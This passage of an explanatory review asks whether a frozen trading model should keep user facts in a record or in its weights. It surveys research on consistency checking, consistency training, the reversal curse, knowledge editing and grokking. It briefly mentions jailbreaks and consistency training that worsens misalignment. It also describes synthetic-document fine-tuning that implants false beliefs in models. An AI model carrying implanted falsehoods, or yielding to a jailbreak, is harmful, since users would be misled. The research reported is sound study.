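A model that gives the most probable answer to each question will pay $30 for a $100 ticket on A and $40 for a $100 ticket on B, and will sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens. A system that uses the averages can't be exploited this way, because they add up correctly. A similar averaging method removes Goldstein's circle. If the system gives each option 2 points for first place and 1 for second, weighted by the probability of each ranking, then A, B and C all score 1, so it is indifferent between them and has no reason to pay for a swap.

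Averaging cannot help when the averages themselves conflict, as they did for flights and hotels, so a system then has to overrule some of the answers. *BeliefBank* (2021) describes a system that does this for simple facts. It stores each answer with the model's confidence in it, such as 0.9 for "a poodle is a dog", along with constraints on which answers imply or exclude others. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an early draft of the same work, stresses that the system adds this memory on top of the model without changing the model itself.

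The system improves the stored answers in two ways. The first is a constraint solver, which gives each answer a weight based on the model's confidence and each constraint a weight of its own. It looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of violated constraints and overturned answers. A setting tuned on separate data controls how much the model's confidence counts relative to the constraints. The second method, called feedback, retrieves relevant stored beliefs for each new question.

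The same solver could make the trading model's preferences consistent. Suppose the model prefers A to B with confidence 0.9, B to C with 0.8 and C to A with 0.55, and the software adds a heavily weighted constraint against circular preferences. The solver reverses the last preference because it has the lowest confidence, and stores the ranking A, B, C. The exploiter can then no longer profit by trading the model around the circle. Unlike Thornley's rule, this removes the inconsistency before the first offer arrives. But the solver can only go by the model's confidence. If the user actually prefers C to A, the system will now get this wrong every time.

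Forecasts need a finer adjustment than true or false. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by guaranteed profit, as Andrews and Sarkar do, but treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market run by a formula. In such a market, a trader who moves the price of an event from q to p gains ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not. Suppose the forecaster gives probability a to rain and b to no rain. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same in either case. The guaranteed profit works out as

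V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For a = b = 0.6, the trader moves both prices to 0.5 and makes about 4 cents in a market with a stake of $1. The study counts a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. This measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 50% and 45% add up to 95%, as do 2% and 93%, but the trader can make only a quarter of a cent from the first pair and 1.6 cents from the second.

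The calculation also provides the correction, because the trader's final prices are consistent with each other. An arbitrage-based forecaster gives those prices instead of its original forecasts. In the example, it would give 50% for rain and 50% for no rain.

The correction changes only the answers included in the calculation, and it can make them inconsistent with other answers. For example, the model might also give heavy rain a probability of 55%. That was compatible with 60% for rain, but after the correction the system rates heavy rain as more likely than rain. The software could enforce both constraints together, along with every other constraint that involves either question, but somebody would have to list them all. In the experiments that took money from people with inconsistent prices, participants applied what they had learned to bets where they had nothing to lose. A frozen model,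 however, doesn't learn from a checker, so it gives the same answers as before to questions the checker doesn't cover.

A correction can make the answers it covers more accurate as well as more consistent. In the diabetes test, Pal and colleagues used software to apply Bayes' theorem to inputs that came entirely from each model. For every model except GPT-4o, the resulting probability predicted the diagnosis better than the model's direct answer did.

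Instructions can also help a little. Pal and colleagues challenged their models' answers and checked whether the models stood by confident answers more often than doubtful ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score on this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.585 to 0.75 when the prompt told it to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others. This habit is useful for a model that negotiates prices, but a customer pressing for a discount can also give the model instructions, and those could work against it.

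### Training for consistency

Training can reach questions that nobody listed. At each step, a training program computes a loss L, which measures how far the model's output is from a target, and changes the weights θ by a small amount in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. Even if the loss depends only on the output, the update changes every weight that contributed to that output, including many that the model uses for other questions. Pressure on behaviour can therefore change the model's internals.

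Consistency training uses this to make a model respond alike to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. The version called bias-augmented consistency training starts from a clean prompt x₀, such as a plain question. The model's own answer to it, y, becomes the target for altered versions of the prompt, for instance one in which the user hints at the answer she would like to hear. The loss is

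L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x)

where the sum runs over the altered prompts x and P is the probability that the model now gives to y. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer as it did without the hint. Nobody has to write the correct answers. A developer of a trading model could use a plain listing as the clean prompt, and versions with a different order or a pushy seller as the altered ones.

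Activation consistency training instead applies the pressure to the model's internal states. Activations are the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it reads a prompt. This method trains the model to have the same activations on the altered prompt as on the clean one. If coherence depends on internal states, one might expect this method to work better.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared the two methods. The researchers had shared that expectation, but their results went against it. According to the summary in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by similar amounts. Training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests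 it should refuse. The one advantage of training on activations was that it barely changed how the model handled harmless requests.

The comparison weakens the idea that a developer has to target a model's internal states to make it behave consistently. It does not support the claim that coherence pressure leaves the weights unchanged, because both methods change them. It also concerns a simple kind of consistency, and a model that ignores hints and pushy sellers may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A however the question is worded.

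Consistency training uses the model's own answer as the target, so it can also spread a fault in that answer to other prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. If a shopping model accepts bad prices from polite sellers, and the polite version is the clean prompt, the model will learn to accept bad prices from every seller.

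A developer who knows what the model should prefer can train those preferences directly. In the portfolio study, the researchers fine-tuned an open model to choose according to a utility function, the expected return minus a penalty for risk, with the penalty set at several levels. The model's choices matched each target closely. Choices that follow a utility function cannot be circular, but writing one for everything a user might want to buy or sell is much harder than writing one for portfolios.

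### Coherence as compression

Another approach lets a model's answers correct one another without a target or a list of constraints. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why this can work. They use "coherence" for something different from consistency with expected utility theory or the rules of probability. They mean how predictable a set of answers is when taken together. For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on to a list of questions, it is

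χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each probability is the one the model gives to an answer after taking in the earlier ones.

In their example, a model asked what people put on burgers assigns 35% to mustard and 30% to mayonnaise. For fries, it assigns 35% to ketchup and 30% to mayonnaise. The most probable answers to the separate questions are mustard and ketchup. But everyone in the example who has mayonnaise on one has it on the other, so the pair "mayonnaise and mayonnaise" has a probability of 0.3, while "mustard and ketchup" has 0.175. The coherence of the first pair is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, and that of the second is −2.51.

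Without the minus sign, these figures are also the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable combinations. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one that compresses best. A set that follows from a few general principles takes less space than one in which every answer is a separate fact. Qiu and colleagues prove that compressible answers generalize more reliably, meaning that their accuracy on a sample of questions is a closer guide to their accuracy on all of them.

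To find such answers, their algorithm picks a question at random, has the model answer it again given its current answers to all the others, and repeats. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using sets of 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, although the procedure never used the correct answers. Runs averaged 46% at their best round, which usually came about halfway through. The model improved because its other answers were in its context, not because its weights changed.

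The experiment is preliminary, and it measured accuracy on the same problems whose answers it adjusted. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was highly coherent and often wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half the new answers from the original context. Coherent answers can also express circular preferences. The rule "prefer the earlier letter, but prefer C to A" is short and makes every choice predictable, but a trader who follows it will keep paying for the same swaps. Whether the algorithm would settle on such a rule depends on the probability the model initially assigns it, which is presumably low for a model trained on human writing.

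The theory defines coherence the same way whether earlier answers affect later ones through a record in the context or through training that changes the model's weights. In practice, the two methods differ in how much they can hold. Qiu and colleagues suspect that their gains levelled off partly because the context window is limited, and they expect training to allow many more questions.

### Freezing a model after such training

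When a developer trains a model with any of these methods and then freezes it, the weights retain the effects of past pressure. The user's trading model may turn down a worse portfolio every time because earlier versions were penalized for accepting one. Her losses this spring cannot have caused that, since the weights were already frozen, but someone's earlier losses, or a loss function that stood in for them, may have. So the claim that pressure acts only on what a system does can be true while she uses the model even if it was false while the developer was building it.

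Once the model is frozen, its trained consistency doesn't change. It covers wordings and goods that resemble the training examples, and any gaps remain until the next version, however often someone exploits them. Until then, only the record and the checker can catch the remaining inconsistencies. If the model has fewer circular preferences, they have less to catch, and the solver has to overrule the model less often.

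Each time the checker overrules the model, it produces a record of the question, the model's answer and a better answer, which is all that fine-tuning needs. If the developer trains on these records, a bad trade in May can change the weights of the model the user gets in the autumn.

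## Reasoning from facts in context and from facts in the weights

The developer could also train facts into the weights, such as that the user sold her car in March. Like a note in the record, this helps only if the model then turns down winter tyres and infers that her garage now has room for a cargo bicycle. Each side of the dispute therefore needs evidence that a model draws such conclusions from facts supplied by the method that side favours.

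### The reversal curse

The simplest conclusion to draw from a fact is its reverse: if A is B, then B is A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact. For facts always worded with the description first, the largest GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For another set, worded with the name first, it gave the correct description 50.0% of the time and the correct name 0.0% of the time. The model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence like this when it is in context.

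Suppose the developer fine-tunes the trading model on the sentence "The man who sold the user a broken lamp is Peter Voss". If someone asks who sold the user the lamp, the model can name him. But the fact matters most when Peter Voss writes with another offer, and the model may not connect him with the lamp. If the sentence were in the notes instead, a search for his name would find it whether his name came first or last.

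If we treat the model's probabilities as degrees of belief, the reversal curse is also a kind of incoherence. Bayes' theorem requires that

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and that after training the model gives the description a probability of 0.9 when it follows the right name and 0.001 when it follows any other. After reading the description, a coherent model would give the right name a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.001), or about 97%. Next-word prediction doesn't enforce this when the name comes first in the training text, because the loss depends on how probable the description is given the name and has no term for how probable the name is given the description.

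Berglund and colleagues found no improvement from larger models, a second family of models or more data. Adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible, didn't help either. The models had the same problem with instructions. Llama models learned rules that paired a question with an answer, and applied them more than 80% of the time when the question came first in the rule, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when the answer came first.

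Facts that models learn from ordinary text show signs of the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing personal information. But Llama models without such privacy training had the same gap.

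Training methods affect the reversal curse, so storing facts in weights may not be enough to cause it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A different way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' performance on reversals by training them on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. They also observed that the curse persists after trillions of words of ordinary training, because a few facts are very common and most are rare. A fact about one user's lamp would be among the rare ones.

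### The same documents by either route

A fair comparison must give the model the same information in context and in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of documents, and separately put the same documents in the model's context without fine-tuning it. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to a right answer and to several wrong ones.

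On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, the model was nearly perfect at reversals with the documents in context but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned score is worse than guessing because the model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training, and these were wrong. So part of the gap reflects a bias towards familiar answers.

The other datasets used invented words, so the model could not rely on facts from its earlier training. After a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", it had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model still did better with the comparisons in context than after fine-tuning on them, but the gap was smaller. The invented words may have been an obstacle, because when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model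 did much worse with the documents in context.

Context had a larger advantage on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements. For example, "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance here, perhaps because simple association gives the right answer to some syllogisms. A model that has often seen X with Y and Y with Z will tend to produce X with Z.

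The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The categories had the same structure as in the real world but new names, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Overall, the model did moderately better with the articles in context than after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model managed some reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, having read that eagles have wings helps it work out that eagles are a kind of bird.

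One test on this dataset resembles a new note about a user. The articles stated only which larger group a category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else about the category. Having the articles in context gave almost no advantage over having the facts in the weights. A model may therefore fail to infer what follows from "the user sold her car" even when that note is in its context.

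Context also became less reliable as it got longer. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in context, because including the rest caused interference. The documents repeated one another, so leaving most of them out may not have lost much information, but a record of several months' trading could cause the same problem. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of the model did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning.

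Lampinen and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on both the documents and conclusions drawn from them matched or beat a model that had the documents in context, even on some questions that only rephrased the original facts. They generated the conclusions by putting the documents in a model's context and asking it to write out what followed. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it might write "zax are shorter than trillips".

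A developer could do this overnight for each new fact about the user. The model would read that she had sold her car, write that she doesn't need tyres or a parking permit, and train on both. But the software could also save those conclusions in the record, where a search for "winter tyres" is more likely to find "does not need tyres" than a note about selling a car. So this result supports both sides. Either way, the conclusion has to be drawn before it is needed, and a model might not think in advance that selling the car leaves room for a cargo bicycle.

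### What a perfect search would add

In the 1920s, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze, and Edward Tolman later took up the work. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past the food and water. When they came back hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. They had learned where the food and water were before they needed either, which psychologists call latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability and that a memory for particular experiences can compensate.

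They sketch the problem formally. Let x be some information, t a task and f(x, t) the correct response. If x is "Plato taught Aristotle" and t is "Who did Plato teach?", then f(x, t) is "Aristotle". After training on this example, a model can usually answer t without seeing x again. It can also answer another question t′, "Who taught Aristotle?", if x is in its context. But it generally can't answer t′ without x, although it has learned the fact and can reverse facts in context. Training adjusted the weights to answer t, and put no pressure on them to store x in a form that could be used to answer t′.

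The same problem arises in the car example. If the training examples only cover whether the user owns a car, they adjust the weights for that question and may have little effect on how the model responds to an offer of tyres.

The experiments used small models trained from scratch. In one, a model learned 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message the model had to encode during training. The model could recite those definitions, and could encode new messages with the definition in context. Without the definition, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols. In another experiment, an agent explored mazes containing 20 objects. It practised finding 15 of them and repeatedly passed the other five, but was poor at finding those five when they became the goal.

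The researchers then added oracle retrieval, which put at least one relevant past episode in the model's context before each task, usually along with some irrelevant ones. This largely solved the codebook problem and a similar problem with reversals. It helped in the mazes, but the agent still did much worse on the five objects than on the others. It helped less on a version of the animals-and-objects dataset, where a model without retrieval could often reach the answer by association. Retrieving only irrelevant episodes gave no substantial benefit, so the improvement did not come merely from a longer input.

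The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. In the reversal experiment, an eighth of the training sequences contained a fact and its reversal together. When the researchers left these sequences out, the model got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right, even with the right episode in its context. The corresponding score for codebooks was about 6%. A record therefore helps only to the extent that the model can reason from it, an ability that comes from training before the freeze.

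The oracle is a much bigger assumption. It always supplies the relevant episode, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately avoided the question of how a system would find it. Real searches often miss the relevant episode, so the experiments show only how much a good record could help if the search never failed.

Models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents. In an earlier experiment by Berglund and others, a model learned that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When the researchers asked it to respond as Latent's AI, it could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations may explain this, and point out that success rates in such studies are usually low. A trading model might similarly reject tyres because selling a car and not needing tyres often appear together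 in ordinary text. Such associations are less help with conclusions specific to one user, such as what fits in her garage.

### Thinking before answering

The models in these comparisons answered immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can recall several facts from its weights and combine them in that reasoning. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this.

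They first fine-tuned the model on documents about two separate sets of 350 invented categories. For the first set only, another model then wrote a few examples of good reasoning, which included recalling relevant facts, self-questioning and checking possible answers. Finally, the researchers trained the model on 974 practice questions using reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make reasoning that ends in correct answers more likely. The second set had neither examples nor practice questions, so it tested whether the model had learned a general way of using facts in its weights.

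On syllogisms from the first set, the model answering from its weights did about as well as the original model did with all the documents in context. It also did well on reversals it could reach through another chain of facts. Its results on the second set were similar, but a model trained on prewritten conclusions gained nothing there, because nobody had written conclusions for that set.

This result is more encouraging for facts in the weights than the earlier ones. A developer could train a model to reason this way once and then fine-tune it on new facts, without listing what each of them implies. The result also makes the two routes harder to tell apart, because the model recalls a fact from its weights, writes it into its context, and reasons from it there, much as it would with a retrieved note.

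That search can fail too. When no other chain of facts led to a reversal, the model did much worse relying on its weights than with the documents in context. It had learned about the fictional celebrities from name to description, so it could identify one from a description only by guessing names and checking whether their descriptions matched. To identify a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a mystery novelist and many others, and rejected each because the description didn't match.

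Guessing and checking works only if the model comes up with the right name and recalls that person's description correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce random names from the list of 120, so that it could come up with any of them. Even so, it often got its stored facts wrong, and its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. Allowing several attempts helped, but a model that didn't reason first made no progress in 16 attempts. A trading model that had dealt with hundreds of sellers would need a much longer search, and something would have to prompt it to start searching.

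The newest model in these direct comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025. Present models reason at greater length and may do better both with facts in context and with facts in the weights. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that strict reversals will stay hard as long as models learn by predicting the next word, because this produces a memory that works like a dictionary, in which it is easy to find a word's definition but not to find a word from its definition.

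### Changing one fact at a time

Knowledge-editing methods are meant to change a fact in a trained model by adjusting a small part of its weights. One method, ROME, finds the layer that seems to store the fact and alters that layer so the model gives a new answer. MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. If either method also updated everything that depends on the fact, it would be the most direct way to give the model an integrated belief.

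In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with questions that require two to four facts. For example, after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, a model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. They edited GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them. Before the edits, it had correctly answered 40.5% of those questions using the old facts. After editing with ROME, it answered 7.4% correctly, or 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such methods hard-code the new fact without integrating it with the model's other knowledge.

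They also built an alternative called MeLLo, which leaves the weights frozen and keeps the edited facts in a separate memory. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and answers the first from its weights. The system then retrieves the closest fact in the memory, and the model checks whether that fact contradicts its answer. If it does, the model corrects the answer before moving on. Suppose the trading model is asked whether the user should buy a cargo bicycle. It might first generate the question of where she could keep it, and answer that her car fills the garage. The system would then retrieve the note about the sale, and the model would correct that answer.

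The percentage of questions each system answered correctly depended heavily on how many sets of edits it had to handle at once, each set containing up to four facts:

| System | 1 set | 100 sets | 1,000 sets | 3,000 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J edited with MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

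The external memory does better at every size, and with one set of edits GPT-J does about as well as it did before any facts changed. But most of that advantage disappears as the memory fills up, because the system has to find every edited fact that a question depends on. If it finds each fact 90% of the time, it finds all three facts behind a question only 73% of the time. MeLLo did much better on real changes, such as new heads of government, where each question involved one edited fact. GPT-3.5's accuracy on those questions fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% as the number of edits grew from 1 to 1,868.

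Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as that man's brother, and should apply the change when a question uses Prince's full name. It should still correctly name Prince's other siblings and his mother. They included only edits that had worked and related facts that the model had gotten right before the edit. Even so, the methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests.

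The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Even with the new fact in context, though, GPT-3 correctly answered only 31% to 69% of the questions that tested simple logical consequences, such as whether a sibling relation runs both ways. In a sample of its answers to these questions, 49% were noncommittal.

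For a trading system, the kind of failure matters as well as the number, because software can respond to "unknown" by asking the user, but a confident wrong answer may go straight into a trade. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each combination of model and method. When LLaMA had the new fact in context, 71% of its failures were answers such as "unknown", and 18% were wrong or irrelevant. After ROME had changed its weights, 45% were answers such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant.

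These tests leave out much of what a developer would do today. GPT-J dates from 2021, and ROME did better on larger models. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still edits GPT-J and tests it on MQuAKE. Editing is also only one way to change weights, and the results are stronger evidence against small, local changes than against training on many documents, which is how models acquire most of what they know.

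### Beliefs that withstand an argument

A developer who wants to embed a fact more deeply in a model can use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume the fact is true, and the developer trains the target model on them. The documents mention the fact in many contexts and state some of its implications, so the method somewhat resembles training on conclusions.

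Researchers have mostly used it to implant false facts, because a model can't have known these already. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that carried a warning label. Training on the documents changed the model's beliefs anyway. So a model's doubts about a source may not keep false claims out of its weights. If a developer trains on months of trading sessions, a seller's lies could enter the weights along with the user's facts, unless something filters out the lies first.

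*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise between the two routes. Researchers trained a model to treat whatever appears in a marked part of the prompt as true. They put each practice fact in the marked part and trained the model on 200 to 500 documents that assumed it. After this training, the model can be given a new fact in the prompt without changing its weights again. The trading system needs something close to this, with notes from the record in the marked part.

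The model accepted the facts more fully than one that had read them in an ordinary prompt. But it was easier to argue out of them over several turns than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This is an advantage for beliefs in the weights, since a seller who wants to get rid of a set of tyres will argue. The trading system could partly compensate with a program that blocks purchases the record rules out, but only if someone has recorded that tyres are ruled out.

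The same firmness is a drawback when the facts change. If the user buys another car in June, the software can correct the record with one new entry. A model that has learned from thousands of documents that she has no car may contradict her when she mentions the new one.

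## The argument that new beliefs must enter the weights

Some researchers think that a record cannot replace training, however well the software keeps it. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They argue that a system that only adds notes leaves the model's weights unchanged. The notes may make the system much better at its job, but without them the model can do only what it could do at the start.

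Xu and colleagues compare the notes to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only if something about a new situation prompts the writer to open it again, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson has it in every situation. They also cite a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and others, in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise requires reorganising knowledge, which a longer diary does not do. On this view, after a year of trading the model has more notes about the user but no better sense of what she likes.

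The claim about competence without the notes is true by definition, since frozen weights do not change. It matters only when the model has to act without the note it needs, so its importance depends on how often that happens. For example, if someone offers winter tyres and the search misses the note about the car, the model can rely only on its original weights. Xu and colleagues try to measure how much such gaps matter.

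### The theorem

Suppose there are k concepts, and each question combines two of them. For the trading model, the concepts could be 20 goods, and each question could be which of two goods the user would rather have. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 goods. The record holds her answers for n of these pairs.

When a pair is in the record, the system looks up the answer and gets it right. When it isn't, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples that the search retrieves. Xu and colleagues assume that it then succeeds at most a fraction a of the time. If N is the total number of pairs, the system's accuracy over all of them is at most

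n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

For this to reach a target t, the record needs

n ≥ (t − a)/(1 − a) × k(k − 1)/2

With 20 goods, a ceiling of 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the fraction is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so the record must contain 143 of the 190 pairs. If the pairs come up at random, some will repeat, and collecting 143 different ones takes about 264 answers on average. With 100 goods, the record must contain 3,713 of the 4,950 pairs.

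A learner that changes its weights can look for a rule that fits the answers instead of storing each one. By a standard result in learning theory, a suitable learner reaches the target with a number of examples no larger than a constant times

(d × log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

where δ is the error it may make (here 0.1), β is the chance that it fails, and d measures the complexity of the rules it considers. For questions with two possible answers, d is the largest number of questions whose answers could come out in every combination.

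If the user's preferences form a ranking, d is only k − 1. With three goods, the questions "A or B?" and "B or C?" can have any combination of answers, but if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. The learner therefore has less to find out, so the examples it needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of goods, while those the record needs grow with the square of that number.

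### How much depends on the ceiling

With a ceiling of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the record needs only 95 pairs. At 0.9 it needs none, because the frozen model already reaches the target on pairs it has never seen. Xu and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply in that case, and that developers have to measure the ceiling for each kind of task. They accept that more examples, a better search or a rule written in the record can raise the ceiling.

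Such a rule is easy to write for a ranking. A list of the 20 goods in order of preference is enough to answer all 190 questions. The software can build the list by asking the user to compare each new good with the one in the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 69 questions. The list is still a record and the model is still frozen, but a model that can read the list now has a ceiling close to 1.

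Xu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with arithmetic on remainders. Each concept is a number, and the answer for two of them is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant c is divided by a prime p. Suppose p is 97, and the answer for 12 and 8 is 5. Since 12 × 8 is 96, c must be 6, and a learner that knows the form of the rule can answer every pair. They point out that language models do badly at such arithmetic when p is large, so a frozen model would have a low ceiling. But this is a weakness in arithmetic, and a frozen model with a calculator could write "c = 6" in its notes and answer every pair too. A learner that also had to learn the form of the rule would need more than one training example.

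Xu and colleagues can also prove a ceiling in some cases, but these proofs support training less than one might expect. If the answer for each pair is independent of all the others, the model can only guess the answers it hasn't seen, but there is also no rule for anyone to learn. For rules with more structure, they have withdrawn an earlier claim and now prove a ceiling only when the possible rules disagree on a large enough share of pairs. This ceiling applies to any learner that sees only the few examples the search retrieves. A system could avoid it by reading the whole record overnight and writing down any rule it finds.

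The comparison is also uneven, because the theorem gives the frozen model whatever accuracy it has in practice but assumes a learner known to suit the rule. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model produces such a learner, and both the knowledge-editing tests and the comparisons by Lampinen and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Xu and colleagues themselves cite a finding that 90% of the parameter changes in ordinary fine-tuning add nothing to a model's knowledge.

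The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect an advantage from training when the user's answers follow a rule that is hard to put into words. For example, she may reliably like some chairs and dislike others, though neither she nor the model can explain why. A network might learn the pattern from a few hundred examples, even if no short note could capture it.

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test this. An agent would work for many sessions with concepts that appear only one at a time, and then have to combine them. The researchers would compare four versions of the agent built on the same model: one that retrieves past examples, one that retrieves written rules, one that trains on its experience, and one that both trains and retrieves. All four would get the same experience and the same amount of computation. The researchers would test each version with and without its notes.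 If a frozen system consistently matched one that updates its weights, Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in that domain. They have not run this comparison on a leading model.

### A network that inferred values it was never given

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small network from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. They kept training it long after it had memorised its examples. Networks trained this way sometimes suddenly begin to answer new questions correctly, which researchers call grokking. The small network did far better than two leading models that had the facts in context.

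One task was to combine two facts, such as who Barack's wife is and when she was born. The network had memorised its training examples after about 14,000 steps, but until then it never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. However, this worked only for facts it had seen combined with others. It never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, even after two million steps.

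Wang and colleagues looked inside the network to find out why. Its lower layers retrieved the first fact, that Barack's wife is Michelle, and its upper layers then retrieved the second, that Michelle was born in 1964. The upper layers could use only facts stored in them, and training stored a fact there only if it was the second step in some example. A fact that appeared in training only on its own was stored in the lower layers, where the upper layers could not use it.

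The network did better at comparisons. To decide which of two people was older, it retrieved both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in higher layers. This worked even for people who had not appeared in any comparison during training.

Wang and colleagues then made the comparisons harder by withholding some people's ages. The network learned only whether these people were older or younger than certain others, and then had to compare two of these people. Each had more than 50 relevant facts on average. The network answered 99.3% of these questions correctly, and it had inferred most of the missing ages.

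GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the same questions using facts in their context. In some tests, Gemini received all the facts, about 28,000 on average. In others, both models received about 5,400 selected facts, which were enough to determine the answer. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The highest accuracy was 37.3%, from Gemini with the selected facts and no written reasoning. When Gemini wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 12%, mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer.

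The network assigned each person a number and compared the numbers, and this method matters more for coherence than the network's score does. A trading model that assigned each good a value and compared the values could not have circular preferences, for the same reason that an expected utility maximiser cannot. This experiment is about as close as any has come to showing coherence inside the weights.

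It doesn't follow that the facts had to be in the weights. A short program could have derived the same answers from the facts in the record, and software could store a value for each good. The network had also trained at length on this one task, while the two language models, both now more than two years old, were given it for the first time in their prompts.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, later tested whether a network that has learned to combine old facts can do the same with new ones. The layers of their network shared weights, which gets around the problem with the upper layers. Once the network could combine old facts, they taught it 2,000 new ones. It could often use a new fact at once if that fact was the first step. For example, having just learned that Anna's landlord is Ben, it could combine this with an old fact about where Ben was born. But it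 failed if the new fact was the second step. When it had already learned that Ben was Anna's landlord and was then taught where Ben now lived, it could not work out where Anna's landlord lived. Using new facts in the second step took either much more training or many more examples that used them.

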